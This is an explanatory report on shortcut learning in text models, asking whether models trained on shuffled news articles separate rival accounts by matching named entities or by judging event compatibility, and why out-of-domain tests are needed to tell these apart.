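# Named Entities or Events: What Text Models Learn from News, and How Tests on Other Texts Reveal It

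## What a shortcut is, and what it means for events to fit together

A language program trained on news learns two kinds of regularities. Some concern events, such as a murder going with a death or an arrest with a trial. Others concern names, such as "Khashoggi", "Istanbul" and "consulate" often appearing in the same articles. Either kind helps the program decide whether two sentences belong to the same story, so a researcher cannot tell from a high score alone which kind it used.

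When the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi disappeared, early news reports gave rival accounts. In one, a team murdered him at the Saudi consulate in Istanbul, and in another he walked out alive. *Query-Focused Scenario Construction* (Wang, Durrett and Erk, 2019) builds a task from such cases. The program gets a query, "Jamal Khashoggi was murdered", and a mixture, which is a shuffled set of sentences from different texts. It has to pick the sentences that belong with the query. A scenario is a set of compatible events that form one account of what happened, and a distractor is any sentence in the mixture from outside the target scenario.

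One correct choice is "He never exited the Saudi consulate but died there." Wang and colleagues note that "died" relates to the murder in the query and "he" probably refers to Khashoggi, so a program can find this sentence by matching either the event or the person. A program that only matched names could easily miss it, because Khashoggi's name does not occur in it. That program would choose the sentence in which a reporter places Khashoggi on a flight from Turkey to Estonia, which contains his name but belongs to the account in which he lived. It would also choose a sentence about his job at The Washington Post, which supports neither account.

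In this report, an event is something that happens as a text describes it, such as a murder, a flight or a verdict. A named entity is a particular person, place, organisation or other thing that the text refers to by name. A lexical cue is a word, or an overlap of words between two texts, that a model can use to predict the right answer without understanding what happened. Event compatibility is how well two described events fit into one coherent account. Most importantly, it does not depend on who takes part in the events, so a murder and a death fit together just as well in a report about someone nobody has heard of.

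### From scripts to statistics

The idea that some events belong together predates the neural networks that now learn it. *Using Knowledge to Understand* (Schank, 1975) defined a script as a chain of causes and effects that describes the normal course of a familiar situation. Its restaurant script has four scenes (entering, ordering, eating, leaving), and each action creates the conditions for the next. A reader who learns that John went into a restaurant and ordered a hamburger can assume that he sat down, and accepts a mention of "the waitress" even though the text has not introduced her. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) described SAM, a program that used scripts in this way.

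Scripts cover routine events, but much news is not routine. In another of Schank's examples, John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant, so he decides to get some arsenic. No script covers this, but the two events still fit together because a reader can work out John's plan. Events can therefore be compatible without belonging to a stock sequence.

Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s wrote their scripts by hand. In 2008 Chambers and Jurafsky, in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, showed that a program could learn relations between events from how often they occur together in text, in their case about a million newswire documents. They defined an event narrowly, as a verb plus the grammatical role of one participant, the protagonist. "Convicted, object" is the event of someone's being convicted. For each pair of events they counted how often the same participant filled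 both roles, and compared that with what independent events would give:

$$\text{pmi}(e_1, e_2) = \log \frac{P(e_1, e_2)}{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)}$$

The score is positive when the pair turns up more often than coincidence would predict. Given a person who pleaded, admitted something and heard a conviction, the program ranked a sentence as the likeliest further event. (Losing one's job came out marginally ahead of an indictment, which presumably reflects whose trials newspapers cover.)

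In this method, the program follows each participant through an article to establish, for example, that the person who pleaded is the person whom the court convicted. It then discards the participants' identities, so the final scores don't include them. When the program had to guess a missing event from the others in a story, the right verb ranked 1,160th on average among roughly 9,000 candidates if the program had followed participants, compared with 1,826th if it had counted every pair of verbs that shared a document. A shared participant is therefore evidence about how events connect, whoever that participant is. A neural network that takes in whole sentences doesn't discard the names, and it can use them in any way that reduces its errors.

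### Why training does not favour the intended rule

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, its weights, until its average error on a set of examples is small. In symbols, the procedure looks for a model $f$ that makes

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

as low as possible, where $X$ is an input, $Y$ the right answer, $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong output and $P$ the distribution from which the examples come. Nothing in the formula refers to how $f$ arrives at its output.

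A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but does not carry out the intended task, and fails when the distribution changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. This network used position, and it did no better than guessing once the shapes were moved elsewhere.

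Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and find three in use. These define a shortcut as a feature that fails when the data distribution changes, a feature whose link with the answer is not causal, or a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. For names in news, the first definition is the easiest to apply, because an experimenter can change the texts and see how the score changes.

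If several rules predict equally well, a model may learn the wrong one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models with equally good scores on held-back data could behave very differently on specially designed tests, even when only the random starting point of training differed. This alone does not explain why models so often learn the easy rule.

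Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data in which the intended feature predicted the answer correctly 90% of the time and a rival feature 85%, but made the rival 64 times as large in the input. The networks relied on the rival more than the best possible classifier would, so ease of extraction can outweigh reliability.

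A model can learn a shortcut even when another input always gives the right answer. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which one input always equalled the right answer and another, ten times larger, agreed with the answer 90% of the time. The remaining inputs were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model got them all right. On new data in which the larger input agreed with the answer only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The standard training method tends towards the smallest weights that separate all the examples with some room to spare, which favours the larger input because it needs only a small weight. The model could fit the training examples where that input was wrong by memorising their noise.

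None of these toy experiments involved names, so applying their results to news is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Matching a surname repeated letter for letter looks much easier for a network than connecting a murder with a man who never leaves a building.

Language models are known to take other sorts of shortcuts. Du, He and colleagues (2022) survey many in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. For example, models that had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another tended to answer yes whenever they saw "never" or "no". The survey concentrates on models with under a billion weights, and among these the larger versions coped better with unfamiliar data. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, cover much larger models that work from a few examples in the prompt, and report that size did not solve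 the problem and in several studies made it worse. The two findings can both be right, because a larger model is better at picking up patterns from a prompt, including bad ones. Newer systems have the problem too. *DynaCF* (2026) deals with reward models, which score other models' answers during training and can come to favour length and formatting over quality.

### How tests measure it

Researchers train a model on some of their examples, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set. The test is in-domain if both sets come from the same source, such as different articles from The New York Times, and out-of-domain if the test set comes from another source, such as short everyday stories. Du and colleagues write the in-domain case as $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$ and the out-of-domain case as $P_{train}(X,Y) \neq P_{test}(X,Y)$. The usual random split gives an in-domain test.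 *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), on the detection of fake news and sarcasm, explains that relying on such a test is a problem because the shortcut is equally present in both sets.

A drop in accuracy on out-of-domain data does not prove that a model uses a shortcut either. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested one model on pairs of sentences that share most of their words although one does not follow from the other. The model got 93.6% right on pairs from its usual source and 56.2% on pairs from a purpose-built test. The purpose-built pairs also contained grammar that is rare in the usual source, so word overlap cannot explain the whole drop.

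Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is a poor measure for picking sentences out of a pile. Suppose a mixture holds 20 sentences besides the query, and 4 of them belong to the target scenario. A program that selects nothing is right about the other 16 and has an accuracy of 80%. F1 gives no credit for sentences correctly left alone. Say a program selects 5 sentences and 3 of them belong. Its precision, the share of its selections that belong, is 3/5 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the belonging sentences that it found, is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

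$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The program that selects nothing gets 0.

Chance level is the score that random selection would get. Four sentences drawn at random from these 20 would include 0.8 correct ones on average, for an F1 of 0.2. Chance level depends on the mixture. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it was 0.45 when a mixture held two news articles, 0.18 when it held many more distractors, and 0.50 on rival accounts that annotators had assembled by hand. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore well above chance on the mixtures with many distractors, but no better than chance on the hand-assembled ones. Two people who tried 30 of the hand-assembled mixtures averaged 0.82, which is a more sensible ceiling there than 1.

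### When a name is fair evidence

Some researchers hold that any correlation between a single word and the answer in a language task is spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this position with a causal one, which treats some correlations differently from others. Joshi and colleagues take the causal view, and their version, which assesses a feature by two probabilities, is useful for names. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the answer. "Spielberg" in a film review is low on both, so a good model should ignore it. A positive review stays positive if another director's name replaces his. "Not" is necessary but not sufficient, and a good model has to use it.

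The name "Khashoggi" resembles both. If another man's name replaces "he" in the sentence about the death, the sentence no longer belongs to the account, because a stranger's death is not Khashoggi's murder. So a sentence must involve the right people to belong, but the flight to Estonia shows that this is not enough. The particular name doesn't matter, though, because changing it everywhere, including in the query, leaves the right answer the same.

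A program that connects "he" with "Khashoggi" is doing part of the intended job. Connecting "Khashoggi" with "Istanbul" because the two words shared many training articles is different, and whether it is a fault depends on what the test is meant to measure. The association is useful to an editor who wants every article on the case, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model has learned that murders go with deaths cannot count a success that came from it. Geirhos and colleagues say the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Wang and colleagues explicitly aimed for general event compatibility, and worried that a model tested only on news could "cheat" by memorising common names.

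Such associations cause errors when a text doesn't match them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Bill Gates goes to Microsoft Building 99. The sentence describes him as a visitor, but a large language model may still label the relation "founder".

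## Training on mixed news articles, and how the model scores a sentence

A neural network needs many thousands of examples to learn to separate rival accounts, and real news contains few. Wang and colleagues explain that one account usually comes to dominate coverage of an event. For instance, nearly all English-language media reported Khashoggi's disappearance as a murder, so text saying he survived is hard to find. The public collections intended for this kind of research covered only the 2014 conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and none set out rival accounts sentence by sentence. Annotators put together 100 mixtures by hand, enough for a test but far too few for training.

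A program creates synthetic training data by shuffling together sentences from different articles and recording which article each one came from. The source article serves as a proxy for the scenario, so two sentences count as compatible if they come from the same article. Nobody has to read the articles, so producing examples takes almost no human effort. But two sentences can appear in the same article for many reasons other than that their events are compatible.

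Synthetic data can also differ from real data in ways that hurt performance. In *The UTexas system for TAC 2019 SM-KBP Task 3*, Cheng, Tomkovich and colleagues (2019) faced the same shortage when they built a program to extract rival hypotheses from graphs of facts. They merged the graphs of three documents and fused a few people or events from each so that the documents had something in common. An entity in these training graphs took part in about 3 statements, compared with 33 in the human-annotated evaluation graph. The program recovered at best about 1% of the facts in the reference accounts, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that this mismatch was the reason.

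### From two articles to a label

The first mixtures of this kind had two articles each. In *Picking Apart Story Salads*, Wang, Holgate and colleagues (2018) paired New York Times articles from the same month, took paragraphs from each until they had at least eight sentences, and shuffled the two sets together. This produced the 573,681 mixtures of the NYT set. They also made 500,000 mixtures from random pairs of Wikipedia articles, called the WIKI set. The task was to sort each mixture back into two groups.

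One NYT mixture combines an article about selling public assets with one about baseball. In two sentences from the first article, Lehman Brothers is among the banks eager to handle state assets in Massachusetts, and William Weld, a former governor of the state, is trying to build support for such sales. In two sentences from the second, the Rays send a 22-year-old player called Dukes down to a team at Vero Beach, and he will apparently still receive his major-league salary of $380,000. These four sentences form six pairs. The two pairs whose sentences come from the same article get the label "same", and the other four get "different".

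A model can match the Massachusetts sentences because they share a place name and the words "state asset". The baseball sentences share no name. A reader connects them by understanding that a club may keep paying a player it has sent to the minor leagues, but a model could also connect them just by knowing that "major-league" and "Rays" are both baseball words.

The 2018 model learned from sentence pairs, half of them "same" and half "different". A BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its vector. The model then estimates the probability that both sentences come from the same article:

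$$P(\text{same} \mid s_1, s_2) = \sigma(\mathbf{z}_1^\top W \mathbf{z}_2)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_1$ and $\mathbf{z}_2$ are the sentence vectors, $W$ is a table of learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The standard clustering method k-medoids uses $1 - P$ as the distance between two sentences and forms two groups, each around a central sentence.

Wang and colleagues added two parts to this basic classifier. Mutual attention lets the model weight the words of one sentence by their relevance to the other, and a context reader gives it a summary of the whole mixture. They compared their models with two baselines. One puts every sentence in the same group. The other runs k-medoids on averages of pretrained GloVe word vectors, with no training on the task.

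| Method | NYT | WIKI |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | 52.7% | 50.9% |
| Averaged word vectors, no task training | 76.4% | 74.9% |
| Basic pair classifier | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| with mutual attention | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| with context reader | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| with both | 84.9% | 81.8% |

The figures are shares of correctly grouped sentences. The groups have no names, so the measure uses whichever matching of groups to articles gives the higher score. This makes chance higher than the first row suggests. With eight sentences from each article, tossing a coin for every sentence would score about 60% on average. The averaged word vectors achieve about two thirds of the best model's improvement over that 60% on both sets, although they ignore word order and the method uses no labels. Training the basic classifier on labelled pairs added only 2.1 points on NYT.

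The additions helped more, including on easy cases. In a sample of 60 NYT mixtures, the basic classifier scored below 65% on 27, and 9 of those combined articles on plainly different subjects. For example, it put the baseball and Massachusetts sentences in one group. With both additions, only 3 mixtures scored that low. Accuracy also fell as the two articles' vocabularies became more alike. The rank correlation between accuracy and topic similarity was −0.40 for the basic classifier on NYT and −0.27 for the full model, so the full model still depended on differences in vocabulary, but less than the basic classifier did.

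### What these labels reward

News articles repeat the names of the people and places they cover, and two random articles seldom share many names, so a repeated name is strong evidence for the label "same". In 2018, Wang and colleagues considered some knowledge of names a legitimate help. One of their mixtures combined an article on Chechnya with one on Afghanistan, and they pointed out that a system could correctly place a sentence mentioning a "Commander Kamal" if it knew the name was probably Afghan. They raised their concern about memorised names a year later.

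Names also seem to make a related task easier. Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, replaced one sentence of a short text with an intruder from a similar text, and trained models to find it. The best model reached an F1 of 95.9% on CNN news and 71.5% on Wikipedia. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the many named entities in the news texts, though they also had fewer news texts to draw similar intruders from.

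Topic words are another easy cue. The language model BERT was trained partly to judge whether one passage followed another, and the wrong answers came from other documents. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue in *ALBERT* that this task mixes up topic with coherence, and that topic is easier to learn. A model they trained this way scored 90.5% on that task, but only 52.0%, about chance, when it had to tell whether two passages from the same document had been swapped. This second test concerns order, and a model could in principle know that two events fit together without knowing which came first. Still, the result shows that a model can be good at telling whether two passages come from the same document without grasping how a text proceeds.

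Different articles usually have different authors, so style may help too. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which programs must find where the author of a text changes. The organisers mix passages of fan fiction and control how similar they are in topic and style. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (Sung, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa on this material. The classifier scored a perfect 1.000 where the topic changed along with the author and 0.633 where the topic stayed the same, against 0.489 for a simple word-matching baseline. Something other than topic therefore helped, but topic helped much more.

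A designer can weaken these cues by taking the wrong answers from the same document. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Cross-Domain Transferable Neural Coherence Model* because sentences from elsewhere might teach a model about genre, topic and writing style. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which presents a method for comparing sentences, used a similar design in one experiment, where the model had to decide which of two sentences came from the same section of a Wikipedia article as a third. In an example from the article on Alice Arnold, all three sentences contain the name "Arnold", so the name doesn't help the model choose. Neither design suits a program that must separate whole accounts, because in that task all the sentences of one article carry the same label.

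### One query and one target

In the 2019 version, the query is one sentence of a target article, and the program has to find that article's other sentences instead of sorting the whole mixture. Wang and colleagues made 100,000 training mixtures for each of several designs. In NYT-w18, named after the 2018 work, the distractors are the sentences of one other article. In NYT-rand, they are unconnected sentences from across the corpus. NYT-4 uses three complete distractor articles and some random sentences.

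How names help a model depends on the design. In NYT-w18, both articles repeat their own names, so a model has to start from the names in the query. In NYT-rand, each distractor probably comes from a different article, so a name that occurs in several sentences is likely to belong to the target, whether or not it is in the query. Repetition loses most of this advantage in NYT-4, because four articles repeat their names.

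The program builds its answer one sentence at a time. It starts with the query, scores every remaining sentence against those it has chosen, adds the best one and repeats. Under the fixed condition, it stops once it has as many sentences as the target article. Under the dynamic condition, it stops when it selects a special end marker instead of a sentence.

### How the model scores a candidate

The model's word vectors come from ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. According to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), ELMo's input layer computes a word's vector from its characters alone. Every "Khashoggi" therefore starts with the same vector, and only the later layers adjust it to the sentence. A BiLSTM then combines the word vectors into one vector per sentence. Below, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of sentences chosen so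 far, with vectors $\mathbf{t}_k$, and $\mathbf{c}_j$ is the vector of candidate $c_j$.

**Attention (COMP).** The chosen sentences are not equally useful for judging a candidate. If the program has already chosen "Jamal Khashoggi was murdered" and a sentence about a team's flight to Turkey, the first is the better guide to whether "He never exited the Saudi consulate but died there" belongs. The model therefore gives each chosen sentence a weight:

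$$\alpha_{j,k} = \mathrm{softmax}_k(\mathbf{c}_j^\top U \mathbf{t}_k)$$

$$\mathrm{COMP}(\mathcal{T}, c_j) = \mathrm{softmax}_j\Big(\mathrm{linear}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{j,k}\,\mathbf{t}_k\Big)\Big)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and "linear" is a learned weighted sum. The matrix $U$ determines what counts as a match. Training can set $U$ so that a candidate about a death gives a high weight to a sentence about a murder. Because a sentence vector holds traces of all the words, training can equally well set $U$ to give a high weight based on a person's name that appears in both.

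In the formula as printed, the candidate affects only the weights. When the query is the only chosen sentence, its weight is always 1, so all candidates tie. The scores reported for COMP are far above chance, so the actual program presumably used the candidate's vector in some other way too.

**Insertion (INS).** The next version also considers where a candidate would go. Each gap between two chosen sentences gets a vector $\mathbf{m}_k$, the average of its neighbours' vectors. The places before the first sentence and after the last take the vector of that one sentence. The model scores every combination of place and candidate, and keeps the best place for each candidate:

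$$z_{k \leftarrow j} = \mathbf{m}_k^\top W[\mathbf{a}_j; \mathbf{c}_j], \qquad \mathrm{COMP\text{-}INS}(\mathcal{T}, c_j) = \max_k z_{k \leftarrow j}$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}_j$ is the weighted sum from the attention step, and the brackets join it end to end with the candidate's own vector, so the candidates no longer tie. Wang and colleagues use order only as an aid, and score the program on which sentences it picks. Knowledge of events ought to help with order, since a trial comes after an arrest, but names can indicate order too. Newspapers tend to give a full name at first mention and a surname or pronoun later, so a sentence with "Jamal A. Khashoggi" probably belongs near the start, whatever it is about.

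**Word relations (RN).** The full model, COMP-INS-RN, also compares individual words. It pairs every word of the candidate with every word of a chosen sentence, multiplies their vectors through a learned table $V$, and adds up the results. It then averages over the chosen sentences and reduces the average to one number:

$$\mathbf{v}_{j,k} = \sum_{a \in c_j} \sum_{b \in t_k} \mathbf{w}_a^\top V \mathbf{w}_b, \qquad r_j = \mathrm{linear}\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_k \mathbf{v}_{j,k}\Big)$$

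The final score of a candidate is $\max_k(z_{k \leftarrow j} + r_j)$. Either kind of match affects this score most directly through $r_j$, which can rise when "died" is in a candidate and "murdered" is in the query, or when "Khashoggi" is in both. A general rule that similar vectors count in a candidate's favour would cover every name in the corpus, but to match "died" with "murdered", the model has to learn a relation between two different words.

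The formula can also be simplified. Every step in it is linear, so adding up all the word pairs gives the same result as adding up each sentence's words first and comparing the totals:

$$r_j = \mathbf{s}_j^\top M\,\bar{\mathbf{s}} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{s}_j$ is the sum of the candidate's word vectors, $\bar{\mathbf{s}}$ is the average of such sums over the chosen sentences, $M$ is a learned matrix and $b$ is a constant. So the relation network, as printed, learns to compare two bags of words. Word order affects the score only through ELMo, whose vectors reflect each word's neighbours.

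### A loss that accepts the easiest correct answer

At most steps several candidates are correct, and the training doesn't prescribe which to take first. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{j\ \text{correct}} p(c_j)$$

where $p(c_j)$ is the probability that the model gives to candidate $c_j$. For the versions with insertion, the sum runs over all correct combinations of place and candidate. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model can learn the "easiest" way to build a scenario.

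Suppose three candidates are correct. One repeats the name from the query and has a probability of 0.70, while the other two match only through their events and have 0.05 each. The sum is 0.80 and the loss is about 0.22. It would be exactly the same if the three shared the 0.80 equally. The next training step also favours the leader. When the correct candidates' probabilities add up to $S$, the push on the score of correct candidate $j$ is

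$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\mathrm{score}_j} = p(c_j)\,\frac{1-S}{S}$$

This gives 0.175 for the candidate with the name and 0.0125 for each of the others, so the candidate that is already easiest gets 14 times as much push as any other.

The model still gets some training on the harder sentences. Each training step starts from a partial scenario made of randomly chosen correct sentences, and this sometimes includes the sentence with the name. The model then has to find the remaining sentences from other cues, which may be events but may also be topic words or other names.

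### Results on news, and a missing baseline

In the fixed condition, the program selects as many sentences as it should, so precision and recall are equal, and the F1 score is the share of selected sentences that were right. UNIF selects sentences at random. AVG, which has no training, always selects the candidate whose averaged word vectors are closest to the average of the sentences chosen so far. PAIRWISE adapts the best 2018 model.

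| Mixtures | UNIF | AVG | PAIRWISE | COMP | COMP-INS | COMP-INS-RN | COMP-INS-RN, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT-w18 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| NYT-rand | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| NYT-4 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The full model scores between 0.15 and 0.19 lower when it has to decide when to stop. Results from the fixed condition are therefore somewhat better than a real user could expect, since a user would rarely know how many sentences the right account contains.

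AVG scores only 0.51 on NYT-w18, where random selection gets 0.45, which is puzzling. Wang and colleagues write that NYT contains "plenty of shallow textual cues", and that an expressive model could do well on it by bag-of-words clustering, or grouping sentences by the words they contain, regardless of order. AVG does roughly that, and in 2018 averaged word vectors had done much better on mixtures of the same kind.

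The way AVG works may be part of the answer. It starts from a single sentence, and one early mistake pulls the average towards the wrong article, whereas the 2018 clustering could use the distances between all the sentences at once. The vectors also changed, from GloVe to ELMo. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* reports that above ELMo's input layer, even randomly chosen words have similar vectors on average. Averages of such vectors would be even more alike, so AVG would have to rely on small differences. AVG also gives "the" as much weight as "Khashoggi". Still, it makes some use of vocabulary, since it scores 0.46 on NYT-rand, against 0.18 for random selection.

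Wang and colleagues' remark concerns an expressive model that can learn which words matter, whereas AVG learns nothing. An untrained baseline can fail badly on a task that is easy for a trained model. For example, on the fan fiction in which the topic changes with the author, Sung and colleagues report 0.410 for word matching by cosine and 1.000 for the trained classifier.

Wang and colleagues don't report results for a trained bag-of-words model, which would have settled how well a model can do on NYT from words alone. Results from related tasks are mixed. Xu and colleagues trained a scorer on averaged GloVe vectors, one average per sentence, to tell Wall Street Journal articles from versions with shuffled sentences. It was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system. The bag-of-words model that Shen and colleagues trained found no intruder sentences at all.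 However, it averaged the suspect sentence and the rest of the text into one vector, so it could hardly compare them, and the intruders came from texts chosen for their similarity.

The relation network is the closest thing to the missing baseline. Adding it raised the scores by 0.06 on NYT-w18, 0.08 on NYT-rand and 0.03 on NYT-4, but it was not run alone. If it had scored near 0.93 alone, that would have meant the attention and insertion steps were hardly needed on news. It would still have been unclear whether the model relied on names or on events, because the bag of words includes "murdered" and "died" as well as "Khashoggi".

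## Why a test on more news cannot tell names from events

The best model in the 2019 experiment picked the right sentences 93% of the time on mixtures of two New York Times articles. Testing it on thousands more New York Times articles would make that figure more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the model relies on names or on events.

### Two rules with the same decisions

Let $f$ be a rule that matches names, $g$ a rule that compares events, and $P$ the distribution of news examples. If $f(x) = g(x)$ for every example $x$ that $P$ can produce, both rules get the same score on any sample from $P$, however large.

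Real rules would disagree now and then. If they do so on a share $\delta$ of news examples, their accuracies differ by at most that share:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_P(g)| \le \Pr_{x \sim P}[f(x) \neq g(x)] = \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, about 37% of random tests with 1,000 examples would contain no example on which the two rules disagree. The rules can also have equal accuracy when $\delta$ is large, because each may be right on some examples where the other is wrong.

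Geirhos and colleagues make this point about their stars and moons, and add an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls but were smelling the paint. With more trials in the same maze, the researchers would have kept concluding that rats see colours well. The apparent ability disappeared only when they controlled for smell.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created such a situation on purpose. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, like "(())", so a model could count the brackets or check the nesting. All 270 models got at least 99% right on new strings of this kind. On strings like "())(", where the counts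 match but the nesting is wrong, some models followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule.

A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These models can't have used that rule on the familiar strings, where it would have been right only about 75% of the time. A model's behaviour on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't always show how it handles familiar data, so the way a model trained on news fails on stories may not show how it handles news.

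The argument also applies only to a model's outputs. Li and colleagues examined the internals of their models on familiar strings and found that some models had components that tracked nesting errors. Those models usually went on to apply the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings, although some of the components worked against that rule.

Ordinary text can produce the same split. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not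 imply the second, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with an expected 50% from guessing.

Testing on newer articles doesn't necessarily help either. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, studied a popular collection of real and fake news on which simple classifiers score about 99%. The real articles all came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier could learn house style instead of truth. Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicate articles, but "said" and the names of weekdays still pointed to real news, and "video" and "featured image" to fake news. When Verma trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones, average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964. The outlets had kept their styles, so the classifier could still use them to separate real from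 fake.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model sees pairs of sentences, and in half of the pairs both sentences come from the same article. The sentences share a name (E) in 80% of same-article pairs and 5% of the others. Their events fit together (C) in 70% of same-article pairs and 30% of the others. Within each group, E and C are independent.

A model that answers "same" whenever it finds a shared name is right about 80% of the same-article pairs and 95% of the others. A model that uses only events is right about 70% of each:

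$$\text{names: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 + 0.95) = 0.875 \qquad \text{events: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 + 0.70) = 0.70$$

A model that makes the best use of both cues does no better than 87.5%. For each observation, it divides the frequency in same-article pairs by the frequency in other pairs. This ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for a shared name, 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21 for no shared name, 0.70/0.30 ≈ 2.33 for events that fit, and 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 for events that don't. The model multiplies the two ratios that apply and answers "same" if the product is above 1, which means that the probability of "same" is above 50%.

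| Shared name | Events fit | Product of ratios | Probability of "same" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 37.3 | 97.4% | same |
| yes | no | 6.86 | 87.3% | same |
| no | yes | 0.49 | 32.9% | different |
| no | no | 0.09 | 8.3% | different |

Adding events to the names-only model changes its probabilities but none of its decisions, so the combined model is also right 87.5% of the time.

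D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two problems, and both occur here. The first is structural failure, in which a model needs the unwanted cue to get the best score in the training domain. In one of their examples, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Here, the events-only model is the only one of the three that ignores names, but it scores 17.5 points below the other two on news, so a researcher who picks the model with the best news score would reject it. The second problem is underspecification. The names-only and combined models have equal news scores, so a researcher cannot use the news test to choose between them.

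Now suppose we test both models on short stories in which two sentences never share a name, but fitting events are as informative as before. The names-only model always answers "different" and is right 50% of the time. The combined model does the same, because without a shared name, even fitting events raise the probability of "same" to only 32.9%. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that it has learned anything about events.

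The error comes from the ratio of 0.21. The lack of a shared name is evidence in news that two sentences come from different articles, but the model applies the same ratio to these stories, where it isn't evidence either way. Without that ratio, fitting events would give 2.33, and the model would correctly answer "same" more often than not.

A different test brings out what the combined model knows. Give each model one candidate from the right story and one from another story, and let it choose the candidate with the higher score. The names-only model gives both the same score and has to guess, so it gets 50%. The combined model chooses the candidate whose events fit, and guesses if both fit or neither does:

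$$\underbrace{0.70 \times 0.70}_{\text{only the true one fits}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underbrace{(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.30 \times 0.70)}_{\text{tie}} = 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70$$

On news, the true candidate alone shares a name in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of choices. Names give a tie in 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 23%. The names-only model guesses in those cases, while the combined model turns to events and is right 70% of the time:

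$$\text{names: } 0.76 + 0.23 \times 0.50 = 0.875 \qquad \text{both: } 0.76 + 0.23 \times 0.70 = 0.921$$

| Test | Names only | Names and events |
|---|---|---|
| News, "same" or "different" | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| News, choice of two | 87.5% | 92.1% |
| Stories, "same" or "different", old threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Stories, choice of two | 50% | 70% |

The combined model and the names-only model both have 50% accuracy on stories, but for different reasons. For the combined model, 50% is no longer the right threshold for answering "same", while the names-only model never had the ability to recognise fitting events. A researcher who doesn't test ranking can't tell these faults apart. Lowering the threshold to 20% would raise the combined model's accuracy to 70%, but it wouldn't help the names-only model, which gives every story pair a probability of 17.4%.

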